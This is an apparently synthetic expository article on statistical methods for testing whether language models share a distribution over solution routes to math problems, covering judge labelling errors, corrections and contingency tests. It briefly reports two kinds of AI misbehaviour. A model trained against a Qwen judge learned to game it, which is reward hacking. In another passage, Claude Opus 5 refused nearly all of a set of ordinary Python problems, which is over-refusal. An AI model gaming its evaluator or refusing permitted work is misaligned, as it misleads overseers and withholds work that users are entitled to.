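# Statistical tests for whether AI models share the same distribution over solution routes

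## Solution routes, and what "the same distribution" can mean

A language model writes text one piece at a time, drawing each piece at random according to probabilities it computes from the text so far. It may therefore solve the same mathematics problem in different ways on different tries. Comparing how two models solve a problem means comparing how often each model uses each route, estimated from a limited number of tries. The tests described here use these tries to assess whether the underlying frequencies of two models, or two groups of models, could be equal.

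Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* that one answer before a change and one answer after it may differ by chance alone. They therefore compare output distributions, meaning the probability that a model gives to every possible text for one fixed input. Nobody can write out such a distribution in full, because the number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length. Most of the differences between these texts are also only in wording, which a mathematician would ignore.

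Sorting solutions into routes removes most of that detail. A route is a class of solutions to one problem that share the same decisive mathematical or logical idea, whatever their wording. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, similarly define a strategy by its "decisive reasoning move", and do not count reordered algebra or a fuller explanation as a new strategy. The prompts behind *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) illustrate the distinction. One prompt asks a model for three routes by requesting solutions that use three distinct mathematical approaches. Another asks for a single route written up three times, as numbered steps, as compact equations and as a long explanation.

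A sample is one solution that one model generates for one problem in a fresh context, with no earlier conversation. The fresh context matters because models tend to repeat themselves. In *Many Solutions, One Answer*, Hou and Tang (2026) left an earlier answer in Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct's context and posed the same problem again. The share of that answer rose by 15 percentage points when it was the one the model gives by always picking the most likely next token, and by 33 points when it was a less common one.

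A model's route distribution on a problem gives the probability that the model uses each route under a fixed prompt and fixed sampling settings. A model family is a group of models from one developer or lineage that share architecture, training data or parent weights, such as Meta's Llama models.

### The cube problem

The example throughout is problem 17 of the 2019 AMC 10A, an American school competition. A child has two red, three blue and four green cubes, identical except for colour, and builds towers eight cubes high, leaving one cube out. The task is to count the different possible towers, and the answer is 1260.

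Art of Problem Solving's *2019 AMC 10A Problems/Problem 17*, a page on a website where competition solvers post their work, gives two ways to count the towers of eight cubes. The first is a bijection, a one-to-one matching between two sets. Each tower extends to exactly one row of all nine cubes, because only one cube remains to add, and removing the last cube from any row of nine gives back a tower. The number of towers therefore equals the number of rows, which is 9!/(2!·3!·4!) = 1260. The second is casework on the colour of the missing cube. There are 280 towers if it is red, 420 if it is blue and 560 if it is green, for a total of 1260.

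When Yang and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the problem, it produced a solution by inclusion–exclusion. The solution starts with all 3⁸ = 6561 ways of colouring eight positions with three colours, ignoring the limited supply of cubes. It then subtracts the colourings with too many red cubes (3489), too many blue (1697) and too many green (577). This removes some colourings twice, so it adds back the 406 with too many of both red and blue and the 56 with too many of both red and green. The result is again 1260. Yang and colleagues classify this solution as casework. The running example counts it as a separate route because no step depends on which cube is missing. That is a judgement, and the coarser classification would leave two routes to compare instead of three.

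Suppose two models, A and B, each solve the problem thirty times. All sixty solutions reach 1260, and they fall into routes as follows. The models and counts are invented.

| Route | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Bijection | 18 | 9 |
| Casework | 9 | 15 |
| Inclusion–exclusion | 3 | 6 |
| Total | 30 | 30 |

Model A used the bijection in 60% of its samples, casework in 30% and inclusion–exclusion in 10%. Model B used them in 30%, 50% and 20%. The most common route differs, but proportions from thirty samples can vary considerably by chance. A model with a 45% chance of using the bijection on each sample would produce 13.5 such solutions in thirty on average, with a standard deviation of about 2.7. The observed counts, 18 for model A and 9 for model B, are both within two standard deviations of that average.

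### Why the frequencies might agree

Equal counts could have had more than one explanation. The bijection is short and leaves nothing to add up, so two models with nothing in common might both favour it because it is plainly the best route. They might also favour it because both learned from the same worked solutions. The bijection is the first solution on the Art of Problem Solving page, and Yang and colleagues warn that material of this kind may have been in the training data of the models they examined.

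Hou and Tang found that models can agree often even when no answer is more correct than another, a case where the first explanation accounts for less. Their symbolic problems assign five entities to five values under a list of exclusions that leaves two, four or six valid assignments, and the prompt accepts any of them. They drew 32 responses per problem from each of three models from different families and took each model's most frequent valid assignment as its default. Pairs of models had the same default on 63–81% of the problems, compared with the roughly 30% expected if one model in each pair had chosen uniformly among the valid assignments.

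Hou and Tang predicted the default fairly well with a simple rule that fills in the entity with the fewest remaining candidates first, tries values in the order the prompt states them, and reports the first complete assignment. Reversing the stated order of the values moved the answers by 38 to 42 points towards the assignment that the rule then favoured. This suggests that a good part of the agreement came from three models reacting similarly to the same prompt, rather than from finding a best route or directly recalling a memorised one, though shared training may be why they react alike. The rule describes the models' outputs, not what happens inside them, and it is far from complete. On new problems, it identified a model's most frequent valid answer in 63–69% of cases but matched only 44–49% of individual responses. It also concerns complete assignments rather than routes to one answer,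 so it applies to something like the cube problem only by analogy.

Training gives a separate reason to expect models to concentrate on few routes, whether or not they are the same routes. d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, studied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer and rewards the correct ones. Every correct solution earns the same reward, so a route that starts out slightly more common collects more reward in total and becomes more common still. In 14 of 15 comparisons on one small model, Qwen2.5-3B, training left correct solutions less varied. But this mechanism does not determine which route becomes dominant. d'Aliberti and colleagues also compared eight responses from two commercial models, four from each, with eight from only one of them. For all 21 pairs of the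 seven models, the mixture contained more distinct correct solutions than the single-model sets did on average. Similar training had evidently not led all the models to the same solutions.

### Null hypothesis and p-value

A statistical test begins with a null hypothesis, a specific statement that the data may contradict. For the cube problem, the natural null hypothesis is that models A and B have the same route distribution. If that is true and the samples are independent, a solution's label, A or B, is unrelated to its route, and every way of assigning the thirty A's and thirty B's to the solutions is equally likely.

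A permutation test uses this to find out how surprising the observed counts are. It shuffles the model labels on the sixty solutions, which splits them at random into two groups of thirty, and calculates how far apart the groups are by a measure fixed beforehand. It repeats this many times. The p-value is essentially the proportion of shuffles in which the groups are at least as far apart as the real models were. Rauba and colleagues add one to the number of such shuffles and one to the total, so 499 of them in 9,999 give a p-value of 500/10,000, or 0.05. Other tests calculate the p-value from a formula, but it is still the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a discrepancy at least as large as the one observed.

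Many analysts follow the convention of rejecting the null hypothesis when the p-value is below 0.05, so they wrongly reject about one in twenty true null hypotheses. The p-value is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true.

A large p-value does not show that two models are the same. Rauba and colleagues explicitly note that their test detects only differences that its similarity measure registers, so a failure to reject leaves open whether the full distributions are identical. The number of samples also affects a test's power, which is the probability that it rejects when a difference is real. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) measured power on deliberately altered models. With an average of ten samples per prompt, its best test had a median power of 77.4% across several kinds of alteration, but it did much worse when the only change was running the model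 at half the usual numerical precision, and would have missed most of those cases.

### Three claims of sameness

People who say that two models have the same distribution over routes may have any of three things in mind.

1. On each tested problem, models A and B have equal route distributions.
2. Averaged over a population of problems, models A and B use each route equally often.
3. Models from different families differ no more than models within one family.

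Equality on each problem is the meaning closest to what the cube counts address. Gao and colleagues formalised the equivalent for raw text. Their null hypothesis is that two models, under the same decoding parameters, give equal probabilities to every completion of every prompt in a set. This is hardly worth testing when the models are known to be different. In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of ten samples per prompt, their test distinguished every pair of different models in every trial, except for pairs within the Llama family. For the Llama pairs they cite, it succeeded in about three-quarters of trials. Equality is at least conceivable for routes, which are much coarser than text, because two models can share a route distribution without having a sentence in common. Testing it requires a good number of samples from both models on every problem, but the route labels can be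 specific to each problem. The result applies only to the tested problems, and a clear difference on any one of them refutes equality.

Testing equality on average requires labels that mean the same thing on every problem. If "casework" means sorting by the missing cube on the cube problem but splitting an equation by the sign of a variable on another, then a statement that both models use casework 40% of the time may not describe any one kind of reasoning. Yang and colleagues define their labels separately for each problem and do not assume that a label such as "casework" means the same thing across problems. An analyst who wants averages has to devise broader categories that apply to every problem, and these will be less informative about any single one. The analyst also has to define a population of problems and draw many problems from it. Even one solution per model per problem would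 then give an unbiased estimate of the average frequencies, though it would provide almost no information about any one problem.

Testing the claim about families requires several models from each of several families, all working on the same problems. With only two models from different developers, there is no other distance to compare theirs with. The labels can be specific to each problem, since one can measure distances within problems and then average them. Gao and colleagues made an early comparison of this sort. They estimated distances between the outputs of 13 models that continued passages from Wikipedia, and found that models of the same family were closer together than models of similar size. This counts against the family claim for wording, in models from 2024 or before, but it may not hold for mathematical ideas. Hou and Tang's results hint in favour of the claim. On the symbolic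 problems, gpt-oss-120b shared its default assignment with its smaller sibling gpt-oss-20b 82% of the time, and with two models from other families between 76% and 82% of the time. The sibling is at the top of the range, but the differences are small and this is only one within-family pair.

If two models have equal distributions on every problem in a population, their average distributions are also equal, provided the route labels mean the same thing across problems. Equality on the tested problems alone guarantees equal averages only for those problems. Equal averages don't imply equal distributions on each problem, because differences can cancel. Suppose model A uses casework 80% of the time on one problem and 20% on another, while model B uses it 20% of the time on the first and 80% on the second. Both models average 50%, although they differ on each problem.

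Equality between A and B does not establish the family claim, because it implies nothing about other models. If every model matched every model outside its own family on every problem, the family claim would follow trivially, because two models in the same family that match the same outside model must also match each other, so all the distances are zero. But the family claim can also hold when no two models match, for example if six models from three families all differ from one another by the same amount. Equal averages do not imply the family claim either when distances are measured problem by problem, because differences that cancel out in the averages still count in those distances.

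### What belongs to the model and what to its settings

"Model A's route distribution" is shorthand for the model's distribution under a particular prompt, temperature and reasoning setting. Changing any of these can change the probabilities. Temperature controls how strongly the random draw favours the most likely next piece of text. At zero the model nearly always picks that piece, and higher values make the others more likely. The reasoning setting controls whether, and how much, the model works through a problem before it answers.

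ModeBench, a benchmark by d'Aliberti and colleagues, shows how large these effects can be, because a program identifies each solution as well as checking it. Distinct solutions are distinct answers in some of its domains, but in its algebra domain they are different series of steps to one answer, which is close to what route means here. On algebra problems of the second difficulty level, GPT-5.6 Sol produced one route on average in 512 responses, although at least five exist. In a separate comparison, d'Aliberti and colleagues removed a hint about the order of operations from the prompt. The expected number of different routes among eight correct solutions then rose by 0.87 for GPT-5.6 Sol and by 0.79 for GPT-5.4. The result for Grok 4.3 was inconclusive. An analyst who kept the hint might have attributed to the models a lack of variety that the prompt partly caused.

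Reasoning can make a model's solutions more or less varied. d'Aliberti and colleagues measured the probability that two correct responses to a problem give different solutions. With reasoning switched off, it fell from 0.226 to 0.145 for GPT-5.6 Sol and rose from 0.154 to 0.364 for Grok 4.3. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore appears more varied than Grok 4.3 only with reasoning on, though the sets of problems behind the figures may not be quite the same. Wang, Insulla and Montanari (2026), in *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems*, found opposite effects even within one model. Raising the reasoning effort of Claude Opus 4.8 from low to medium spread its choices over more of the shortest paths through a maze but narrowed its choices in Sudoku. They therefore computed a separate distribution for every combination of model, effort level and prompt, with 100 samples per problem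 in each.

Researchers cannot always give two models identical settings, because providers implement reasoning differently and have different defaults. D'Aliberti and colleagues report that Claude Opus 5 returned reasoning text even with reasoning nominally disabled. Services that offer a model under the same name can also differ. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services that offered Llama models, and 11 of them gave output distributions different from those of the weights Meta had released. D'Aliberti and colleagues therefore describe their comparison as one between deployments and do not claim to have isolated the models themselves, and the same caution applies to A and B.

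### Keeping only correct solutions

Many studies discard incorrect solutions before comparing the rest. Wang and colleagues do this, and they state that they therefore measure "which correct solution a source selects, not how often it is correct". This is reasonable to measure, but the distribution over correct solutions is different from the model's original distribution over all solutions.

Let p(r) be the probability that a model starts on route r, and c(r) the probability that it then reaches the right answer. Among correct solutions, the share of route r is p(r)c(r) divided by the sum of that product over all routes. If c is the same for every route, it cancels and the share equals p(r). Otherwise, keeping only correct solutions favours the routes on which the model makes fewer mistakes. Suppose two models both start on bijection, casework and inclusion–exclusion with probabilities 0.6,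 0.3 and 0.1. The first is always right, while the second fails in half of its casework and never on the other routes. The shares among the second model's correct solutions are about 0.71, 0.18 and 0.12, so the models seem to prefer different routes when they differ only in their accuracy on casework. Keeping only correct solutions can also hide a real difference in preference. If the second model had started on the three routes with probabilities of roughly 0.46, 0.46 and 0.08, the shares among its correct solutions would have been 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the same as the first model's.

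Discarding incorrect solutions has little effect when accuracy is near 100%. In the study by Wang and colleagues, between 98.0% and 99.9% of model responses were valid in every condition. Elsewhere this filter can remove most of the data, for reasons unrelated to mathematics. Claude Opus 5 refused 1,021 of 1,024 requests on one set of Python problems in ModeBench, but solved all of the same problems when d'Aliberti and colleagues used a plainer prompt. Kimi K3 solved about 97% of a set of problems at temperature 1.0 but only 21% at 1.5, where most responses reached the length limit before finishing. If long routes reach such a limit more often than short ones, as seems likely, the remaining correct solutions will overstate how often the model takes short routes. Keeping the failed responses avoids this distortion, but then someone has to decide which route each unfinished solution was taking.

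## Sorting solutions into routes, and the effect of labelling errors

A person or a program has to read the sixty solutions to the cube problem and assign each one a route, and any mistakes carry over into the counts. Researchers either match solutions to a list of routes written beforehand or have a language model, called the judge, group solutions that share an idea. People usually label a sample as well, to check the judge.

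### Lists, judges and granularity

Yang and colleagues took their list of routes for each problem from human solutions, so every new problem needs a new list. *SHAPE of Thinking* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses one list for all problems. It labels the individual steps of a solution using eleven families of problem-solving moves, such as working backward or splitting into cases. The shared list allows averages over many problems, but two solutions by different routes could contain much the same moves. The labelling is also hard to automate. Four of the researchers settled the labels of 1,598 passages by discussion, and the best of six language models reached an F1 score of 77% against those labels (F1 penalises both missing and superfluous labels).

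A judge doesn't need a list, but its instructions determine how finely it divides the solutions. *Rewarding the Rare* (2026) instructs the judge to separate solutions only when their overall strategies are completely distinct. *Poly-EPO* (2026) instructs it to also consider the techniques used at key intermediate steps. On the cube problem, a judge with the coarser instructions might well count inclusion–exclusion as casework, as Yang and colleagues did, while one with the finer instructions would be more likely to separate them.

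This choice can change the result of a test. Pearson's chi-squared test compares the observed counts with those expected if both models had the same route distribution. The table shows its results for the cube counts when the analyst keeps all three routes separate and when they merge two of them.

| Routes compared | Statistic | Degrees of freedom | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three separate | 5.50 | 2 | 0.064 |
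| Casework and inclusion–exclusion merged | 5.45 | 1 | 0.020 |
| Bijection and inclusion–exclusion merged | 2.50 | 1 | 0.114 |
| Bijection and casework merged | 1.18 | 1 | 0.278 |

Merging casework with inclusion–exclusion lowers the p-value from 0.064 to 0.020, crossing the usual 0.05 threshold, even though the solutions are the same. The test statistic barely changes, because the two models divide their solutions between these routes in similar proportions (9 to 3 and 15 to 6). But the merged table has only one degree of freedom, meaning one share that can differ freely between the models, so a smaller statistic is enough to reject. Merging the bijection with inclusion–exclusion is also defensible, since neither sorts the towers by the missing colour, and it gives a p-value of 0.114. An analyst who tried every version and reported the smallest p-value would reject true null hypotheses more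 than 5% of the time. The analyst therefore has to decide which routes to merge before seeing which model wrote which solution.

The judge also has to pool both models' solutions before grouping them, because otherwise we wouldn't know which of A's groups corresponds to which of B's. Sixty solutions may be too many to group reliably at once. In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, the judge first groups solutions in batches of at most eight, then groups one representative from each cluster. Each solution goes into the same final group as its representative. One mistake in the final round can misplace a whole cluster, so labelling errors may not be independent across solutions, although the calculations below assume they are.

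### How far people and judges agree

The same paper also has a detailed check on whether people and judges can tell routes apart. Under its definition, two correct solutions follow different approaches if they differ meaningfully in at least one of three respects:

- the mathematical tools, for example algebra or geometry;
- the structures that set up the problem, for example an auxiliary function or direct substitution;
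- the viewpoint, for example coordinates or classical geometry.

The researchers took 20 problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems, and chose four pairs of model-written solutions to each. They judged that two of the four pairs shared an approach and two did not. Seventeen annotators with degrees in engineering-related fields judged the pairs without seeing the researchers' labels, with two annotators assigned to each pair. The two annotators agreed on 64 of the 80 pairs (80%), compared with about half if they had guessed. The researchers settled the other 16. Agreement was 91% in intermediate algebra but only 67% in geometry and in counting and probability, the category that includes the cube problem.

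The judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, matched the resulting human reference on 85% of pairs. It differed on only 2 of the 64 pairs where the annotators had agreed, which implies that it matched the researchers' ruling on 6 of the 16 disputed pairs. Random guessing could easily produce a score that low, and nothing in these results suggests that the judge can settle the cases people find hard. A second judge, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, also reached 85% but made different mistakes, matching 57 of the 64 clear pairs and, by subtraction, 11 of the disputed ones.

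These percentages describe pairs of solutions, but a table of counts needs a label for each solution. Suppose a problem has two routes and the judge mislabels each solution independently with probability e. The judge is right about a pair when both labels are right or both are wrong, which has probability (1 − e)² + e². If it is right about 85% of pairs, it would then mislabel about 8% of solutions. One kind of error may also be more common than the other. Early versions of the prompt made the judge split solutions that differed only in notation or in a final check, so the researchers told it to merge groups whenever a distinction was unclear. With that instruction, the judge will probably miss some real differences between routes.

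### Similar text and similar routes

The researchers tried two standard measures of text similarity, which would be cheaper than using a judge. One was the overlap in two-word sequences, and the other was the distance between embeddings, which are lists of numbers meant to capture a text's meaning. On the human-labelled pairs, both measures sometimes rated solutions with the same approach as less similar than solutions with different approaches.

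One reason is that most correct solutions share some material whatever their approach, such as the restated conditions and the format of the answer. The researchers scored each problem by how common the words of its solutions were across all correct solutions. The median score was 61%, and both measures were much worse at separating approaches on problems above it. The other reason is paraphrase. Small changes, such as writing y = mx + b as mx − y + b = 0, were enough to push solutions with the same approach further apart than solutions with different approaches.

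They then tested five measures on a larger scale, with the judge's clusters as the reference. Each trial compared two sets of four solutions to the same problem, one of which covered one more approach than the other. A trial counted as a success if the measure rated the set with more approaches as more diverse. The easiest tier compared one approach with two, and the harder tiers compared two with three and three with four. The measures did well in the easiest tier and substantially worse in the others. A measure that can only tell one route from many is of little help in comparing models like A and B, which both use several routes and differ in how often they use each.

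Ju, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Path Divergence*, had tried to reduce the influence of wording by having a language model summarise each solution as a list of short steps, then comparing the embeddings of those steps. For each of 100 problems, a judge examined the pair of solutions that this measure rated most different. The judge found different strategies in 53% of these pairs, compared with 40% of pairs chosen using full-text embeddings and 27% of random pairs. But in the tiered test, this measure declined like the others.

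*The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) reports a better result for embeddings. The researchers removed the final answers, clustered the solutions to each problem by the distance between their embeddings, and checked the clusters against pairs labelled by two mathematical annotators. Precision was 0.88 and recall was 0.84. The annotators' agreement with each other on 600 pairs gave a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement on 80% of evenly split pairs would give a kappa of about 0.6, so their pairs may have been easier to judge. Embeddings may therefore be adequate when routes differ greatly, but an analyst would have to check this on hand-labelled pairs from the problems being studied.

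### Errors that affect both models alike

Suppose the analyst separates only the bijection from everything else, and the judge mislabels 15% of the solutions of either kind, whichever model wrote them. This is a little worse than the 8% estimated above. A model that truly uses the bijection with probability θ will then appear to use it with probability

0.85θ + 0.15(1 − θ) = 0.15 + 0.70θ.

True shares of 0.60 and 0.30 appear as 0.57 and 0.36, so the difference shrinks from 0.30 to 0.21, which is 0.7 times its true size. The number of samples needed for a given power is roughly proportional to one over the square of the difference, so it about doubles (1/0.7² ≈ 2). The apparent shares are also closer to a half, where sample proportions vary most, which raises the factor to about 2.2 here.

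*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the general formula for judges that mark answers as correct or incorrect, and the same algebra applies to two routes. Let θ be the true share of bijections, q₁ the probability that the judge correctly labels a bijection, and q₀ the probability that it correctly labels any other solution. The expected apparent share is (q₀ + q₁ − 1)θ + (1 − q₀), so any difference between two models shrinks by the factor q₀ + q₁ − 1.

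If the models have equal shares, the formula gives them equal apparent shares too, so independent errors of this kind do not create false differences, though they make real ones harder to find. The same holds with three or more routes, where a confusion matrix replaces q₀ and q₁. Each column of the matrix gives the probability of each label for solutions of one true route. If two columns are identical, the labels do not distinguish those routes, and no number of samples will reveal a difference between models that lies only in how they divide solutions between the two.

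### Errors that depend on the model

A judge that misreads one model's style causes a different problem. Suppose A and B both use the bijection 60% of the time, but B often lists the colours as it goes, and the judge's only error is to mistake a quarter of B's bijections for casework. B's apparent share is then 45%, which creates a false difference of 0.15. With thirty samples per model, a test at the 5% level would report this difference about one time in five. With a thousand, it would do so almost every time. Such errors could also hide a real difference.

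Error rates measured on one model's solutions need not hold for another's, and *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* contains an extreme example. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, with a reward for correct solutions whose approach was rare according to a judge based on another Qwen model. Before training, this judge counted an average of 2.03 approaches in sixteen correct solutions, and GPT-5.2 counted 2.30. After training, the Qwen judge counted 1.66 and GPT-5.2 only 1.43. The model had learned to write solutions that the Qwen judge labelled as different approaches but GPT-5.2 labelled as the same one. The example is extreme because most models are not trained against the judge that later labels their solutions.

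Two judges can also agree on the main findings but disagree about how much two models differ. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 5 both found fewer approaches in all four versions of Qwen2.5-3B trained by reinforcement learning than in the untrained model. But with GPT-5.2 as the judge, one version trained to vary its wording covered 1.52 approaches, compared with 1.79 for the version with ordinary training. With Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 1.76 and 1.79.

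Blinding removes some of these errors. The analyst can strip out model names, shuffle the solutions and put them all into the same format. Style may still reveal the model, so it helps to replace each solution with a short statement of its central idea before grouping. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) reports that this step made the judge's clusters significantly more consistent. The language model that writes these summaries can also misread a style, so the analyst still needs to check each model's solutions.

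### Repeated ratings and second judges

Asking the same judge to label a response again mostly tests whether the judge is consistent. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) had seven open-weight models rate each response ten times under each of three prompts, for 52,500 ratings in total. The models judged whether the response gave the correct answer, not which route it took. In the subset with equal numbers of correct and incorrect responses, the intraclass correlation between two ratings of the same response was between 0.50 and 0.93, even among responses with the same true label. Ten ratings therefore carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. Under their model, even an unlimited number of ratings would carry less information than two independent ones.

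They also simulated how correlation between ratings affects a majority vote. With independent ratings, a vote of ten raised accuracy from 86% to nearly 100%. When the correlation was 0.90, accuracy stayed at 86%. If a judge mislabels a particular bijection as casework because of how the model wrote it up, it will usually repeat the error. Repeated ratings do help when the judge alternates between two labels, and that inconsistency is a useful sign that a person should read the solution.

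A second judge from another family is more useful, but the gain is limited. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, and found that together they were worth about two independent votes. Evidence on the benefit of changing family is mixed. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for product data, judges' errors had a correlation of 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them. But in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found almost no difference among recent leading models that chose the better of two responses, with a correlation of 0.42 between providers and 0.40 among Google's Gemini models.

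None of these studies concerned solution routes, but they suggest that agreement between two judges is weak evidence that a label is right. The analyst also should not treat the two sets of labels as twice the data. Hossain and colleagues found that up to 28% of comparisons were significant when they counted every judge's vote as an independent observation but not when they counted each pair of responses once. It is better to repeat the whole comparison with the second judge's labels and have a person review the solutions on which the judges differ.

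### Correcting the counts with human labels

A hand-labelled subset allows the analyst to estimate the judge's errors and correct for them. Solving the formula above for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Lee and colleagues recommend:

θ = (apparent share + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

With a 15% error rate for each route, an apparent share of 0.57 becomes (0.57 − 0.15)/0.70 = 0.60, and 0.36 becomes 0.30. For more than two routes, the analyst multiplies the vector of apparent shares by the inverse of the confusion matrix. The correction restores the size of the difference but not the lost power, because dividing by 0.70 enlarges the sampling error by the same factor. Uncertainty about the error rates q₀ and q₁ adds to the sampling error.

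The correction assumes that the judge makes the same errors on the hand-labelled solutions as on the rest, a condition that *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) calls confusion-matrix stability. This assumption fails if the judge's errors depend on the model and the analyst pools the models' hand-labelled solutions. In the example where the judge misreads a quarter of B's bijections and none of A's, a pooled subset with equal numbers of bijections from each would give an estimated recognition rate of 87.5%. Dividing both apparent shares by 0.875 gives 0.69 for A and 0.51 for B, a larger false difference than before the correction. Using separate error rates for each model gives 0.60 for both. With three routes, this requires six error probabilities per model, and because the routes are specific to the problem, the analyst may have to estimate them again for every problem.

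A simpler alternative is the difference estimator, a form of prediction-powered inference. It starts with the share of all a model's solutions that the judge assigns to a route, then adds the human share minus the judge's share on the hand-labelled solutions. For B, this gives 0.45 plus about 0.15, or about 0.60. The estimator works for each route separately, whatever errors the judge makes, if the hand-labelled solutions are a random sample of that model's solutions. Lee and colleagues show that it becomes biased if the true shares in the labelled subset differ from those in the rest.

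The difference estimator can also be more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction. Suppose the true share is 0.60, a judge with a 15% error rate has labelled a very large number of solutions, and 100 solutions have been labelled by hand. The standard error is about 0.039 with the difference estimator and 0.051 with the Rogan–Gladen correction. Using only the 100 human labels gives 0.049, so in this case the Rogan–Gladen correction is worse than not using a judge. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also favours refined versions of prediction-powered inference because they have smaller variance, especially when the judge is poor. With sixty solutions to the cube problem, reading them all is easier than applying any correction.

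Knowing the true labels of even a few responses can greatly improve estimates of overall shares. In three of Zhang and Martinez's settings where the judge could barely tell correct from incorrect responses, revealing the true labels of five to seven responses cut the average error in the estimated share of correct ones from 0.286 to 0.030. They chose those responses so that their mix of correct and incorrect resembled the whole, so the result somewhat overstates the improvement a random draw would give. The correction did not make the labels of individual responses more accurate.

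All these corrections assume the human labels are correct. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows that when the labels contain errors, the estimated error rates describe the judge's agreement with the annotators rather than its accuracy. The analyst can also correct for the annotators' errors if their error rates are known and their mistakes are independent of the judge's given the true label. On counting problems, where two annotators agreed on only 67% of pairs, much of the disagreement may be over what counts as a different route, which a correction cannot resolve.

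## Contingency tests on one problem and on many

Once every solution has a route label, the counts for one problem form a contingency table, which shows how many of each model's solutions took each route. Statisticians have tested such tables for more than a century, and their existing methods are mostly sufficient for a single problem. Combining many problems is harder, because the most obvious method can hide a difference between models that is clear on every problem.

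### Pearson's test on the cube problem

Of the sixty solutions to the cube problem, 27 use a bijection, 24 use casework and 9 use inclusion–exclusion. Each model wrote half of the solutions, so under the null hypothesis of Pearson's test, each model's expected counts are half of these totals, or 13.5, 12 and 4.5. For each model and route, the analyst squares the difference between the observed and expected counts and divides the result by the expected count.

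| Route | Model A | Model B | Expected for each | Contribution of both models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bijection | 18 | 9 | 13.5 | 2 × 4.5²/13.5 = 3.0 |
| Casework | 9 | 15 | 12 | 2 × 3²/12 = 1.5 |
| Inclusion–exclusion | 3 | 6 | 4.5 | 2 × 1.5²/4.5 = 1.0 |

Each squared difference is divided by the expected count because larger counts vary more by chance. The contributions add up to a statistic of 5.5. If the null hypothesis is true and there are many samples, the statistic approximately follows a chi-squared distribution. With two degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of routes, the probability of a value of at least x is e^(−x/2), so the p-value is e^(−2.75), or about 0.064. The analyst would not reject equality at the 5% level.

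The likelihood-ratio statistic, usually called G, is an alternative to Pearson's statistic. It is twice the sum of O × ln(O/E) over all the cells, where O is the observed count and E is the expected count. It measures how much more probable the data are if each model has its own distribution, fitted to its own counts, than if both share one. For the cube problem, G is 5.59 and the p-value is 0.061. The two statistics nearly always agree in large samples. When many expected counts are small, the chi-squared distribution usually approximates G less well than it approximates Pearson's statistic, so Pearson's is the safer default.

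### When the counts are small

By a common textbook rule, the chi-squared approximation is acceptable if no expected count is below 1 and at most a fifth are below 5. The cube table breaks this rule because two of its six expected counts are 4.5. With ten samples per model instead of thirty, all six would be below 5.

The Fisher–Freeman–Halton exact test does without the approximation. It holds fixed the number of solutions from each model and the total for each route, which leaves 238 possible tables for the cube problem. Writing C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k things from n, the probability of the observed table under the null hypothesis is

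C(27, 18) × C(24, 9) × C(9, 3) / C(60, 30) ≈ 0.0044.

The p-value is 0.075, the total probability of all tables no more probable than the observed one. With only two models and two routes, this is Fisher's exact test.

A permutation test that measures the difference between the models with Pearson's statistic also gives a p-value of 0.075 over all possible shuffles, because the two methods happen to count the same tables as extreme. Ten thousand random shuffles would usually give a value between 0.070 and 0.080. The p-value from the chi-squared approximation was therefore slightly too low here, but the decision stays the same. The permutation test also works with any other statistic, and with tables too large to enumerate.

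Exact methods cannot make up for a lack of data. Suppose each model solves a problem three times, and all of A's solutions take one route while all of B's take another. Even this result, the most extreme possible, has an exact p-value of 0.1. With two routes, four samples per model are the fewest that can give a p-value below 0.05.

### More than two models

Suppose a third model, C, uses the bijection 12 times, casework 12 times and inclusion–exclusion 6 times. The expected counts for each model are now 13, 12 and 5, and Pearson's statistic rises to 5.93. The degrees of freedom are the number of models minus one, multiplied by the number of routes minus one. This gives four degrees of freedom here and a p-value of 0.20. Model C lies between A and B, so it adds two degrees of freedom but very little evidence of a difference. The permutation test extends to three models by shuffling all ninety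 labels at once.

The null hypothesis is now that all three models share one route distribution. If the analyst rejects it, they need further tests between pairs of models to find which ones differ. The number of pairs grows from 3 for three models to 21 for seven.

### Why pooling problems fails

When there are many problems, testing the summed counts can be misleading. Suppose models A and B each solve two problems thirty times, and each problem has two routes.

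| | A, route 1 | A, route 2 | B, route 1 | B, route 2 | Pearson's statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem 1 | 24 | 6 | 6 | 24 | 21.6 |
| Problem 2 | 6 | 24 | 24 | 6 | 21.6 |
| Pooled | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 |

The models have opposite preferences on each problem. Every observed count differs by 9 from its expected count of 15, so each problem contributes 4 × 9²/15 = 21.6. The two problems together give 43.2 with two degrees of freedom, for a p-value of about 4 in 10 billion. In the pooled table the differences cancel completely, so the pooled test addresses only the claim about averages.

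Pooling can also create a difference where there is none. Suppose A and B both use casework 80% of the time on one problem and 20% on another. After the analyst discards failed solutions, A has 40 left on the first problem and 10 on the second, while B has 10 and 40. If the counts match the probabilities exactly, casework accounts for 34 of A's 50 solutions and 16 of B's. Pearson's statistic for the pooled table is 12.96, with a p-value of 0.0003, even though the models use casework at the same rate on each problem. Equal numbers of samples from both models on each problem would prevent this, but an analyst who keeps only correct solutions will rarely have them.

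### Consistent differences across problems
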